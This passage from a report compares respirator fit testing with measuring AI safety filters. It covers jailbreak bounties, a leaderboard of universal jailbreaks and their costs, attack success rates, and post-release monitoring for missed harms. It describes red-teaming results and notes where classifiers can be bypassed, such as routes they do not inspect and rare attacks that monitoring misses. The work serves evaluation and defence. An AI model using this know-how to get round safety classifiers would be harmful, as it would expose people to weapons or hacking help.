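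If the demonstration had ended after five days, Anthropic could have reported a result about as clean as the bounty's. The prizes may have made a difference, since Anthropic announced them only on the third day. The participants also had an automatic grader that told them whether each answer was detailed enough, so they could improve their attacks faster than a real attacker could. The grader made some mistakes, but correcting them would have changed only 0.26% of its results.

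Anthropic has kept running bounties since then. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes an invitation-only programme. In May 2025, the participants moved straight on to another, which tested the classifiers guarding Claude Opus 4.

### The 2026 system and the problem of small counts

Cunningham and colleagues put four systems through similar bounties:

1. The first was a new build of the original design, with separate classifiers for prompts and answers.
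2. The second was the single classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt.
3. The third added a cheaper classifier in front, which passed about a tenth of the traffic to a stronger one.
4. The fourth, which Anthropic calls production-grade, begins with a *probe*, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activity as it writes. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. According to Anthropic, the whole system adds only about 1% to the cost of computing.

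The researchers counted *high-risk findings*, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail a model without safeguards gives.

| System | High-risk findings | Queries | Findings per 1,000 queries | 95% interval | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 0.073% |
| 2. Single classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 0.038% |
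| 3. Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 0.036% |
| 4. Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 0.050% |

The system in the first row had the same basic design as the one in the first bounty, but it refused less than a tenth of a percent of live traffic instead of 44%. Four of the 13 findings got it to answer all eight questions, and participants said these had taken them 27 hours on average. The questions and rules had changed a little, but much of the first bounty's clean result probably came from a threshold too strict for any company to use.

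The fourth system has the lowest rate of findings, after an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, but that rate depends on a single event. Cunningham and colleagues describe the fourth system's result as the strongest of the four, and Anthropic calls the system substantially more robust.

The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare and independent events, shows how little one event can prove. If the expected number of findings is μ, the chance of seeing none is e^(−μ), and the chance of seeing exactly one is μe^(−μ). The 95% interval runs between two extreme values of μ:

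- At the lower end, one or more findings would occur only 2.5% of the time: 1 − e^(−μ) = 0.025, so μ = 0.025.
- At the upper end, one finding or none would occur only 2.5% of the time: e^(−μ)(1 + μ) = 0.025, so μ = 5.57.

Dividing by 198 gives a range from about 0.0001 to 0.028 findings per thousand queries. The upper end is more than 200 times the lower, and the range includes the first system's rate of 0.0187. If the fourth system were as easy to break as the first, 198,000 queries would yield 3.7 findings on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic would have needed roughly 100,000 more queries without another finding to bring the top of the range below 0.0187, and still more to account for uncertainty in the first system's rate.

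The newer designs look better as a group. Systems 2 to 4 together had 8 findings in 993,000 queries, less than half the first system's rate. If all four systems were equally easy to break, the newer three would do that well by chance about 4.5% of the time, so this is fairly good evidence that the change of design helped. But there is almost no evidence that the fourth system is harder to break than the second or third.

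Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because queries are not independent. One person may send thousands while working on a single idea, and several findings may exploit the same weakness. For the last two systems, Anthropic increased the bounty rewards, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants practice questions with marking lists. These changes probably made the attackers more effective, in which case the real improvement is larger than the measured one.

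A bounty can also miss attacks that people outside it can find. No attack in the third system's bounty answered every question in as much detail as a model without safeguards would. But according to a footnote, experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic's statement that nobody has yet found a universal jailbreak refers to the fourth system, and the paper reports no comparable attempt by outside experts to break it.

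Anthropic knows far more precisely how often its filter refuses people than how hard the filter is to defeat, because the 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the classifiers running in the background. That rate is slightly higher than the rates for the second and third systems.

### Putting a price on a jailbreak

Anthropic's bounties all tested Anthropic's own models. Comparing companies requires trying the same attacks on every model. FAR.AI, a research non-profit that has also red-teamed Anthropic's classifiers, did this in summer 2026 and published the results with a proposed minimum standard for safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

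The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. AI models generated the requests, and outside experts reviewed the more technical half. The researchers also collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A computer chose 1,000 of the combinations at random and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. Three rounds of testing then narrowed them down:

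1. Each attack faced eight requests per area, and had to succeed on at least half.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests in that area, again with a pass mark of half.
3. The remaining attacks faced all 72 requests, and counted as universal if they succeeded on at least 75%.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
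|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

An expert's attack was about 12 times as likely as a random one to work universally on Grok and about 26 times as likely on Gemini, the two weaker models. The costs in the table assume random search, so a skilled attacker would probably pay less.

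FAR.AI counts an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on 75% of requests, which is like answering six of eight questions. Anthropic's threshold is higher. Cunningham and colleagues would call six of eight a high-risk finding, and they required all eight for a universal jailbreak. So "no universal jailbreak" is a stronger claim from FAR.AI than from Anthropic, although FAR.AI tested weaker attacks.

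Grok's hacking safeguards were the cheapest to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the price at $24, the money spent on that test divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The technical report also estimates what an attacker who needs only one would pay, giving near-copies of the same jailbreak less weight than separate discoveries. That attacker would spend $206 if they first screened each attack on a few requests, and $954 if they tested every attack in full. The price for the same safeguards therefore varies about fortyfold with assumptions about the attacker, although the ranking of the four models stays the same.

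The $14,000 figure is a lower bound calculated from a random search that found no working attacks, not a measured price. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true share of working attacks could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Timm and colleagues calculate how much an attacker would spend to find one at that rate. The same figure appears for Grok and Gemini in biology, where random search also found nothing. Because the figure depends on the size of the search, a larger search without a success would raise it.

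The automatic grader missed 23.6% of real successes in a human-checked sample. If it missed that share throughout, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fail the final round. FAR.AI therefore probably undercounted the universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini. The size of this error is unknown for the stronger companies, because the sample contained no real successes against their models.

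The leaderboard's main limit is that FAR.AI fixed all its attacks in advance. A person or program that adapted to each refusal might have broken the two models that withstood these attacks. The leaderboard therefore falls between a fixed test and full red teaming. FAR.AI also tested only the interface that each company sells to developers.

All four companies' models date from July or earlier. The security company Gray Swan has tested newer models but reports a different measure, the chance that an attack succeeds within one attempt. In the November 2026 results of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, that chance for chemical weapons is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, it is 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon.

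### The score with and without attack

The drop from a mask's sealed efficiency to its worn efficiency shows how much protection it loses in use. MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, publishes a similar figure for AI called the *Resilience Gap*. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) defines it as

Resilience Gap = safe answers without attack − safe answers under attack

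where both terms are percentages of all answers. The same hazards and the same grading rules apply to both halves, so the difference should come from the attacks alone.

MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that, in tests with the earlier version 0.5, attacks lowered the safety scores of 39 text models by an average of 19.8 percentage points. Five models that also accept images lost 25.3 points. MLCommons grades models on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent. Its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* shows that, under attack, 29 of the 39 text models fell by one grade and six by two, and none scored above Good, the middle grade. MLCommons did not name the models, so a buyer could not use these results to choose between them.

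A small gap isn't always good. Suppose one model gives safe answers 98% of the time normally and 80% under attack, and another falls from 60% to 50%. The second model has the smaller gap, 10 points against 18, but it gives harmful answers to half of the attacks. The benchmark paper warns about this and recommends treating ordinary safety and resistance to jailbreaks as separate properties. Masks have the same problem, since a mask that stops only 20% of particles when sealed can't lose more than 20 points when worn.

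The Resilience Gap and the drop in a mask's efficiency also have different causes. A worn mask loses efficiency mostly through leakage. In the benchmark, the attack prompts go through the same safeguards as the ordinary ones, so the gap would not reflect a request that never reached the classifier.

### Rates, hours and dollars

The UK's AI Security Institute has mostly measured how long its own experts take to break a model's safeguards. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes two models released six months apart. The institute's team broke the first in about ten minutes with an attack that was already public, but needed more than seven hours to break the second. With another model, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes to break and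 others about five hours.

Davies takes the longer times as a sign of progress but does not consider the models secure, because the team had broken every model it had tried. Davies attributes the progress to deliberate investment in safeguards. In a competition the institute ran with Gray Swan, a model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attack.

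Davies calls hours "a pretty rough metric". They depend on the team's skill, the attacks it already knows, and luck. If an attack is equally likely to succeed in any hour, a single success after seven hours is consistent with an average time of about 2 to 280 hours. Hours can also rank systems differently from other measures. The one attack that got Anthropic's second system to answer every question took 100 hours to find, while the single high-risk finding on the fourth system took 30, even though the fourth had fewer findings per query.

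| Measure | Examples | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1.4% to 6.2% per attempt (Gray Swan) | How many attempts an attacker can make |
| Findings per 1,000 queries | 0.005 to 0.019 (Cunningham and colleagues) | The skill and time behind each query |
| Hours | 10 minutes to over 7 hours (Davies) | Who spent the hours, and with what tools |
| Dollars | $24 to over $14,000 (FAR.AI) | The attacker's skill, and falling AI prices |

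A success rate depends heavily on which attacks the tester includes, though it looks the most precise of these. Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers gave harmful answers to 86% of Anthropic's synthetic attacks, but only about 14% of a sample of prompts from the first bounty. The model versions and pass marks differed somewhat, but the researchers had also removed synthetic attacks that failed on a model without safeguards, while the bounty's prompts included many failures.

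Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 5.7% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would succeed at least once 44% of the time. At 1.4% per attempt, the figure would be 13%. Real attempts are not independent, and someone who adapts to each refusal should do better. Success rates also change when the attacker can continue the conversation. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) compared single-message attacks with attacks over several turns, and the success rates differed by up to 35 percentage points in one direction and 55 in the other, depending on the model. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has an interest in showing that single-message tests are inadequate.

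Measuring a safeguard's strength in dollars makes it easy to compare with an attacker's budget. But FAR.AI's figure is proportional to the price of using the model, so if a company halved its prices, its safeguards would appear half as strong even though they hadn't changed. The figure also leaves out wages and the cost of building FAR.AI's attack software, which Timm and colleagues assume the attacker already has.

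None of these measures shows how much damage a jailbreak could do once someone has found it. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum has proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how broadly they work and how easy they are to use. Ease of use matters because a jailbreak that took an expert 100 hours to find may take the next person a minute to copy, and hours and dollars measure only the first discovery.

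## Checking protection after release

When a worker passes a fit test with a fit factor of 100, about 1% of the particles have got into the respirator. US employers must still plan as if the same respirator will let in 10% at work. Oberg and Brosseau explain that the required fit factor is the respirator's *assigned protection factor*, which is 10 for an N95, multiplied by a safety factor of 10. An assigned factor of 10 also means that employers can use the respirator only where the air contains at most ten times the legal limit of a hazardous substance.

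The margin allows for the difference between a mask's protection in a short test and during a day's work. Researchers have measured that difference by putting samplers inside respirators that workers wore on the job. An AI filter needs a similar check after release, but its failures are much harder to find.

### What samplers found inside respirators

A *workplace protection factor* is a protection factor measured on the job, counting only the time when the respirator is on. It is therefore usually higher than Popendorf's effective protection factor, which covers the whole shift.

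Workplace measurements have sometimes shown that a rating was far too high. In 1978, NIOSH gave powered respirators, which use a fan to blow filtered air to the wearer, a protection factor of 1,000. After a complaint that those at one workplace seemed to fall short, two NIOSH researchers tested some on workers bagging silica and measured factors of 16 to 215. NIOSH later cut the rating to 50 for tight-fitting models and 25 for loose hoods and helmets, according to OSHA's *Assigned Protection Factors* (2006). Such studies are still rare. According to *Powered Air Purifying Respirators (PAPRs) for Protection from Respirable Dust*, neither NIOSH nor the manufacturers recommend a method for testing respirators in the field.

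For half-mask respirators, the class that includes N95s, OSHA pooled 1,339 measurements from 16 studies in smelters, foundries, battery plants and other workplaces. The geometric mean protection factor was 307, but 5% of the measurements were below about 15, and 2.8% were below 10. The assigned factor of 10 is therefore a minimum that nearly everyone gets, well below the protection a typical wearer gets.

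These figures probably overstate the protection that workers get in ordinary workplaces. The researchers trained and fit tested the workers, and in some studies they watched them one to one. OSHA left out another 403 measurements, some of them because the studies did not meet its rules for respirator programmes, and 7.7% of the excluded measurements were below 10. Also, all but three of the 422 measurements that OSHA added after its first analysis came from 3M employees testing 3M respirators. Only 0.5% of the added measurements were below 10, compared with 3.9% of the original ones. Newer respirators may be better, as OSHA suggests, but it would be good to have independent tests confirm this.

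Some fit-tested workers get less than the assigned factor. *Workplace protection factors for an N95 filtering facepiece respirator* (2007) reports 49 protection factors measured in a steel foundry, ranging from 5 to 753 with a geometric mean of 119. According to *OSHA sets final respirator protection factors*, some experts thought OSHA should have assigned N95s a factor of 5.

### How well does a fit test predict protection?

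Most early studies found no link between workers' fit factors and their protection at work. Zhuang, Coffey and colleagues (2003), in *Correlation Between Quantitative Fit Factors and Workplace Protection Factors*, suspected this was because those studies included only people who had passed a fit test. They therefore gave some of their 15 foundry workers badly fitting respirators, in jobs where the air was clean enough that respirators were optional. Each worker took a fit test before and after a work period of an hour or more, and kept the respirator on throughout.

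Across 55 such periods, the fit factor explained 55% of the variation in workplace protection (both on a logarithmic scale). It explained 32% in the periods when the mask passed the fit test, with a fit factor of at least 100. In periods with a fit factor above 500, it was not significantly related to workplace protection. Two periods with similar fit factors, 1,340 and 1,450, had workplace protection factors of 102 and about 143,000, though the higher figure is rough because the sampler found almost no iron inside the mask.

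So a fit test finds bad fits well but doesn't reliably rank good ones. The safety margin was more than enough in this foundry, where the workplace protection factor was at least 13 even when a respirator had failed the fit test. But the workers kept their respirators on between the test and the job. Zhuang and colleagues warn that fit varies a good deal each time someone puts a respirator on, so a test result may not predict protection on another day.

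An AI company could also adopt a margin, for example by assuming that its filter will miss ten times as much harm in use as in tests. But there is no reason to think ten is the right number for AI. Respirator regulators could check their margin against hundreds of measurements from real work, and the powered respirators needed a correction factor of twenty or more.

### Running a filter silently

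To collect comparable evidence for an AI filter, a company can start before the filter blocks anything:

1. Run the new classifier on live traffic but ignore its decisions, while the existing safeguards stay on. Anthropic measured its 0.05% refusal rate in this way.
2. Log every score, along with the route and the versions of the classifier, model and policy.
3. Draw one sample from the exchanges that the classifier flagged and another from those it did not.
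4. Have people label both samples without seeing the scores.
5. Turn on blocking, then repeat the sampling and labelling.
6. Retest after every change to the model, the product or the policy.

A silent run shows how many harmless users a filter would refuse before it refuses any of them. It is less reliable for measuring misses, because users who never see a refusal have no reason to reword their requests, so the company needs to sample again after it turns on blocking. This second sample cannot show whether the model's answers to blocked prompts would have been harmful.

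Classifiers need retesting because they can perform worse even when they haven't changed. In Shire and Kim's example, an update to the language model raised wrong refusals from 1% to 15%. A new product feature can open a route that the classifier doesn't inspect. The policy can also change. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) added a rule against agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if the answer itself contains nothing harmful. On one of two datasets, two classifiers that had never learned this rule caught about 12 percentage points fewer of these violations than of the kinds they had learned.

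### Finding the misses

Users may complain about wrong refusals, but they have no reason to report harm that the filter misses. Sandoval and Topcu point out that harm that gets past a classifier looks like ordinary allowed traffic, so the number of blocked requests doesn't reveal it either. If blocks fall by half, attackers may have given up or found wording that gets past the filter.

The company therefore has to look through exchanges that its classifier considered harmless. Suppose reviewers label 3,000 of them, chosen at random, and find nothing harmful. If the true share of harmful exchanges is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000. Setting that to 5% gives the largest share that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

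p ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%

If 0.1% of 10 million unflagged exchanges should have been flagged, the filter missed 10,000. The same arithmetic applies to OSHA's respirator data. None of 162 measurements on one type of respirator fell below a protection factor of 10, but the true share below 10 could still have been as high as 1.8%. That was good enough for OSHA, which tolerates 5%.

For rare harms, finding no misses in a sample of 3,000 exchanges is almost no evidence that the classifier works. If 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful, as in the earlier base-rate example, a sample of 3,000 would contain no harm 97% of the time even without a classifier. To show that there are at most 10 misses in 10 million exchanges, reviewers would have to label 3 million exchanges without finding a miss. At one minute each, that would take 50,000 hours.

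Reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise only 80% of the harmful exchanges they read and find none in a sample of 3,000, the true share could be as high as 0.125%, rather than 0.1%.

### Sampling where harm is likely

Reviewers will find more misses if they read more of the suspicious traffic, such as exchanges that scored just below the threshold or came from accounts with earlier flags. The company then has to correct for having chosen them unevenly. If reviewers read one in ten exchanges from a group, each harmful one they find stands for ten:

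estimated misses = sum over groups of (exchanges in group / exchanges labelled) × harmful ones found

Here is how a company might spend the same 3,000 labels on 10 million unflagged exchanges:

| Group | Exchanges | Labelled | Harmful found | Each stands for | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score just below the threshold | 20,000 | 2,000 | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| Other exchanges from previously flagged accounts | 80,000 | 500 | 1 | 160 | 160 |
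| Everything else | 9,900,000 | 500 | 0 | 19,800 | 0 |

The corrected estimate is 220 misses. Without the correction, 7 harmful exchanges in 3,000 would give an estimate of about 23,000 misses in 10 million, about a hundred times too many.

But the zero in the last row is weak evidence because it comes from only 500 labels. That group could still contain about 59,000 misses, and a single harmful exchange in the sample would have added 19,800 to the estimate. The uneven sample gave developers seven misses to learn from, but it puts a looser limit on the total than 3,000 random labels would if none were harmful. A company that wants both examples to learn from and a tighter limit needs to keep a good-sized random sample alongside the targeted one.

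The groups also depend on what the company already finds suspicious. If a new kind of attack comes from an account with no history and the classifier scores it as harmless with high confidence, it falls into the last group. A second classifier of a different design could search that group more cheaply than people can, although it may miss some of the same attacks.

### Noticing when traffic changes

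*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes how the security company Sangfor finds misses in the filter it sells to businesses such as banks. Sangfor learns about new jailbreaks from customers, its own red team, research papers and security forums. It learns about new kinds of harmful content mostly from customer complaints, but the system also searches for them automatically. The system measures how far each live exchange is from the ten most similar examples in the filter's training data, and groups the exchanges that are farthest away. If a group has at least 30 exchanges, people check whether it is a new kind of harm.

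Once they confirm a problem, the system writes new training examples and retrains the filter, which takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with the 40 to 90 hours Sangfor's staff used to need. Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats, and staff took over the other one, an attack in a less widely used language. A retrained filter goes live only if its F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one.

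On test messages taken mostly from live traffic, the original filter caught 43% of requests for help with gambling, and the retrained one caught 99%. Sangfor studied this category because the filter was failing on it, so 43% isn't the filter's overall catch rate. The results show how quickly the company can fix a weakness after finding it, but not how many weaknesses remain. The minimum group size of 30 also suits common problems better than rare ones, because one careful person asking about a weapon would never form a group that large.

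Sandoval and Topcu look for change inside the classifier instead. They trained two small add-on models to read its internal activity and estimate the chance that each decision is wrong. One checks "safe" decisions for misses, and the other checks "unsafe" decisions for wrong refusals. An alarm goes off when likely errors become more common than they were in normal traffic, and nobody has to label anything until then.

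A simulation with Llama Guard 3 gradually added material from harm categories that the add-ons had not seen in training. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, which covered ten categories, but by then the new material made up a median of 11.5% of traffic. On the simulation's schedule, about 420 items from the new category would have arrived by that point. This could be quick enough to catch a popular new jailbreak, but a harm that never exceeds 1 exchange in 100,000 would probably not trigger the alarm. After the alarm, updating the add-ons restored the earlier performance in 79 of 100 cases within a fixed labelling budget. The rest needed more labels or a retrained classifier.

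The same estimates can be used to correct a classifier's decisions as well as to raise alarms. Across three classifiers and two datasets, these corrections caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items that the classifier had missed. Their effect on the share of harmless items blocked ranged from a fall of 5.3 percentage points to a rise of 7.0. An AI judge supplied the labels for most of this work, and its labels often, but not always, matched human labels.

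*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general method. It compares a classifier's outputs on labelled test data with its outputs on unlabelled user data, using features that tend to change when the classifier makes mistakes. A statistical test then shows whether accuracy has probably fallen by more than an agreed margin. But overall accuracy is a poor guide when harm is rare. If 100 of 10 million exchanges are harmful, a classifier that misses all of them and makes no other mistakes is still 99.999% accurate. The method is probably more useful for detecting a rise in wrong refusals, or for testing traffic where harm is common.

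### Learning from failure reports

User reports cost less than labelling, but there are few of them and some are wrong. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to use such reports to improve a filter without retraining it. The system turns reported mistakes into written rules, which it supplies to the filter's model when a similar case comes up. Where similar reports disagree, it writes narrower rules.

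To avoid trusting a rule too soon, the system uses a cautious estimate of how often the rule is right. With s reports in favour of the rule and none against, and a 5% chance of overestimating, this is

cautious estimate = 0.05^(1 / (s + 1))

One supporting report gives 22%, while twenty give 87%. In simulated use, the system did better than the fixed filter and still worked well when 20% of the reports were mislabeled.

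In real reports, people also report the two kinds of error unequally. On a public chatbot, most complaints will be about wrong refusals, so a filter that learns only from complaints would tend to become more permissive. Sangfor has an advantage because its customers are businesses that want to know when their users get harmful answers.

AI companies also publish reports about misuse of their products, typically describing accounts they have banned. These reports can prove that a kind of misuse happens, and the more detailed ones may show which product was involved or how long the activity lasted. They can't give a miss rate, because they cover only cases someone found. A company that bans 200 accounts may have caught nearly all the misuse or a small part of it. If it bans 400 the following year, misuse may have doubled, or detection may have improved.

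Such reports would be more informative if companies said how they found each case. Suppose outsiders, such as victims or the police, report 50 accounts to a company, and its classifier had already flagged 40 of them. That suggests the classifier catches about 80% of such accounts. If it flagged 200 accounts in all, the true total would be about 250 (200 / 0.8). Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by catching two samples of animals and counting how many appear in both.

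The calculation assumes that outsiders are equally likely to notice the accounts the classifier catches and those it misses. It might work reasonably well for fraud, where victims often complain, but it would work badly for someone who asks how to make a weapon, since outsiders may notice nothing until the person uses the weapon.

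## What a published safety rating should state

Few people who buy a mask or an AI product read the test report. Most see a number or a level, which can be accurate and still mislead them if it is published without the test conditions.

Until 2026, ASTM F2100 rated only the materials in surgical masks, and ASTM explicitly left out respiratory protection. But ANSI's *Standard for Medical Face Masks, ASTM F2100-23* calls the classes "Level 1 barrier" to "Level 3 barrier", which a buyer could easily mistake for levels of protection. The two Level 3 masks that Tomkins and colleagues tested on people kept out 60% and 75% of particles.

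### An optional leak test

ASTM published F3502, its first standard for cloth masks and similar products, in 2021. The current edition, *Standard Specification for Barrier Face Coverings* (2024), requires a laboratory to seal the covering's edges and test it with the same kind of salt particles used to test N95s. The covering must stop at least 20% of the particles for Level 1 or 50% for Level 2. ASTM acknowledges that this test doesn't account for leakage and that the levels "do not imply specific protection levels".

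Manufacturers have to do a "design analysis" of where the covering might leak on faces of different sizes, instead of measuring the leakage. They choose how to do this and only have to describe their general approach.

In *Do They Really Work?* (2022), Freeman, Burch and colleagues tested 13 masks on a 3D-printed face. With all edges taped, an N95, a surgical mask and two of the 11 fabric masks stopped at least 20% of particles. With tape only at the nose, chin and jaw, only the N95 did. The share stopped by the surgical mask fell from above 90% to below 20%. This drop was much larger than in most other experiments, perhaps because the face was rigid and the airflow was as high as in the N95 test. Freeman and colleagues warn that results from sealed masks may create "a false sense of security".

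A manufacturer can also choose to measure leakage on people. According to Nelson Labs, the test can use ten people with a range of face shapes and sizes, who wear the covering for a version of the fit test. The result is a "leakage ratio", which means the same as a fit factor.

Recruiting a panel with the right mix of faces takes more work than clamping samples into a machine. Even the sealed test was so expensive that Armistead and colleagues paid for only five of the required ten samples of each product, and they did not use the leakage option.

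The ratio also can't show why a covering performs badly. A ratio of 1.25 could come from a perfectly sealed covering whose material stops only 20% of particles, or from one with a 99% filter and about 80% of the air leaking around it. Buyers therefore also need the result with the covering sealed.

NIOSH requires the leakage test for two voluntary labels. "Enhanced Performance" requires a ratio of at least 5, which means keeping out 80% of particles, and "Enhanced Performance Plus" requires at least 10, or 90%. Both are demanding, since face coverings typically have ratios between 1 and 4 in the studies that Armistead and colleagues cite.

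The label can be misread even when it gives a measured ratio. These coverings are mainly meant to catch what the wearer breathes out, but the test measures only what gets in. ASTM therefore bars manufacturers from using the ratio to make claims about outward protection, but NIOSH tells manufacturers that a higher ratio indicates better protection for other people. NIOSH may well be right, because one study found that inward and outward leakage were similar, but a buyer can't tell from the label that this is an inference. CDC's *Overview of The ASTM F3502-21 Barrier Face Covering Standard* also says buyers can choose coverings by their labelled leakage, although it describes the measurement as non-mandatory.

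People may misread AI safety scores in the same way. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a public dashboard of scores for 18 AI models and a study in which 21 volunteers explored it. Twenty said they understood what a score represented, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent. The volunteers were judging their own understanding, so the true numbers may be lower.

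The dashboard also gives two scores for the same tests. One averages a model's results across several versions of each question, and the other counts only its worst result on each question. The worst-result score was 14 to 37 points lower, depending on the model, so a company that publishes only one of them needs to state which.

### What AI safeguard standards ask for

No AI standard yet has the standing of F2100 or the N95 rules, but several organisations have proposed what developers should measure or report. GovAI makes seven recommendations about safeguards against biological misuse:

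1. Report results on shared benchmarks for each type of biological risk, along with wrong refusals.
2. Report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and how well the model performs when they do.
3. Report separately on each major form in which the model is available.
4. Specify how the safeguards will get stronger as the model becomes more useful for causing biological harm.
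5. Report how new findings lead to reassessment and updates.
6. Set up special access for vetted researchers as models become more capable in science.
7. Add other oversight if those researchers get a model with fewer restrictions.

GovAI also sketches a way to combine several kinds of evidence into one "safeguard level". A single level would be convenient, but people could misread it as easily as a mask's level unless the separate results appeared beside it.

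FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, is closer to a pass mark. Timm and colleagues chose easily obtained attacks and based the standard on publicly described defences that several leading developers already use in their products, so a company that fails can't argue that nobody knows how to do better. To meet the standard, a model's safeguards must prevent any known or easily found attack of the chosen kinds from reliably getting usable help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

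Failing the standard is therefore strong evidence of weak safeguards, but passing is much weaker evidence of good ones because the attacks in Version 1.0 are all fixed in advance. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the standard as a floor and suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems.

Version 1.0 also sets no limit on wrong refusals. All of its test requests are harmful, so a model that refused everything would pass. A government that used the standard for purchasing would need to add its own limit.

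AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes a process but sets no pass mark. The developer first states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind. Naming the attacker matters because a filter that stops a curious teenager may not stop a funded group with months to spare. The developer then lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. AISI recommends that outsiders gather or review some of the evidence. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* extends this process by using red-team results to estimate how much effort an attacker would need and then to argue about the remaining risk.

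The EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing of the riskiest general-purpose models, but Emmerson and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify which tests count as good evidence. The EU's Code of Practice, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act, leaves companies similar freedom. In its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work. They must also send the EU's AI Office a report before releasing a model, according to the law firm BCLP. But the EU doesn't require a standard attack-tested figure that buyers could compare.

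| | Component or whole system | Attacker effort | Wrong refusals | Retesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Each major form of the product | How easily people can bypass the safeguards | Required | When new findings emerge |
| FAR.AI's Minimal Standard | Model and safeguards, through the developer interface | Cost in dollars, for fixed attacks | Not measured | With each major model release |
| AISI | Safeguards together or separately | Judged against named attackers | Not among the five steps | Regular, on the developer's own plan |
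| EU Code of Practice | The model, taking account of its context | Adversarial testing, with no set measure | No set measure | Continuous |

Only GovAI asks for wrong refusals to be reported, although they are among the easiest of these items to measure. Scale Labs already lists them beside the risk scores on its FORTRESS leaderboard.

None of the four sets an expiry date for a result, whereas a respirator fit test is valid for at most a year. Nine of the 12 company policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) include commitments about when or how often to run evaluations. Such a commitment helps a buyer only if the published result is also dated.

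A shared reporting form would make omissions easier to spot. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to develop one, called STREAM, for tests of how well a model answers questions about chemical and biological weapons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used it to compare reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found that each included useful details that the other two left out. STREAM covers dangerous abilities, but a similar form could cover safeguards.

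### A model rating statement

Here is what such a form might look like for an invented chatbot:

| Harbour Chat 3 | Safety filter rating |
|---|---|
| Product tested | Web app and developer interface, with all safeguards on |
| Harm tested | Help with chemical or biological weapons |
| Attacker assumed | One person without laboratory training, working for up to a month |
| Fixed-set score | Classifier caught 950 of 1,000 harmful prompts from a private set (95% interval 93% to 96%) |
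| Attack test | 60 paid outsiders, 1,500 hours, 150,000 queries. Two attacks got detailed answers to at least six of eight questions, and none to all eight |
| Coverage | Classifier inspects an estimated 80% to 90% of harmful attempts |
| Wrong refusals | 0.06% of live conversations, and 30 of 250 routine biology requests |
| Test dates | 5 to 30 October 2026 |
| Expires | 30 April 2027, or earlier if the model, classifier or policy changes |
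| Not covered | Other harms, copies of the model on other companies' platforms, and people who switch to another model |

The seller of this product could truthfully advertise that its filter catches 95% of harmful prompts. The coverage line lets a buyer work out that the filter probably catches only 76% to 86% of harmful attempts across the whole product, even if nobody rewords a request. The model itself may refuse some of the rest.

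The attack test shows what happens when people do reword their requests. With only two successes, the expected number could be from 0.2 to 7.2, so a buyer should hesitate to prefer this product to one with four successes in a similar test.

The statement needs two figures for wrong refusals because 0.06% alone would mislead a university biology department, where the filter might block about one routine request in eight. The six-month limit is arbitrary, and a product change can make a result out of date much sooner.

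### Does the detail help attackers?

A company could object that a statement like this helps attackers choose what to target. The objection is strongest for coverage, because naming a route that has no classifier, such as the unprotected add-on in the earlier example, would invite people to use it.

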